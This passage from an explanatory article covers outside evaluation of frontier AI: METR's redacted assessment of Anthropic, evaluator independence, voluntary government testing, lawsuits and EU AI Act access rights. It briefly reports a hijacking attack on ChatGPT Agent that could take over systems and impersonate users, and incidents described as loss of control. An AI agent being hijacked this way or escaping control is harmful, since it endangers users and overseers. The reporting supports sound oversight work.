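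On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

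Outsiders would have liked to see that evidence because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic significantly uncertain. Outsiders can read METR's judgement but can't check whether they would have reached the same one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

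The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They had worked only from the risk report. The later team had stronger rights but saw far more, so Anthropic had far more to remove. I think this will be a general problem with deep access. The better an evaluator's evidence is, the more likely it is to include something a competitor could use, and the more the public has to take the evaluator's word.

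Evaluators' independence from developers is also important. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has more to lose from a bad relationship with a leading developer than a nonprofit that accepts no payment. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

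### What the law requires

Developers have granted most of the access described so far voluntarily, even to governments. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI as voluntary. Such agreements give the tester no right to the next model, but they can be productive. In 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

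A government can also get information by suing a company, because a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawsuits might reveal a great deal about past incidents, but they are a slow way to find out what a model does and help only after something has gone wrong.

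The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a right of access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

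This right belongs to the Commission. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a university or nonprofit may get access that way, but neither can demand access for its own research. The article also doesn't specify the depth of access. Depending on what the Commission asks for, an API might offer the same controls that ordinary customers have, or it might include log-probabilities and a model with reduced safeguards.

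The code of practice goes further for outside evaluators, though companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model's release. Access should cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models are exempt if they count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

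Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the combination of legal and technical protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But the company publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators, and the promise covers only those it chooses. A researcher who tests the same model from an ordinary account, without applying, still depends on the terms of service.
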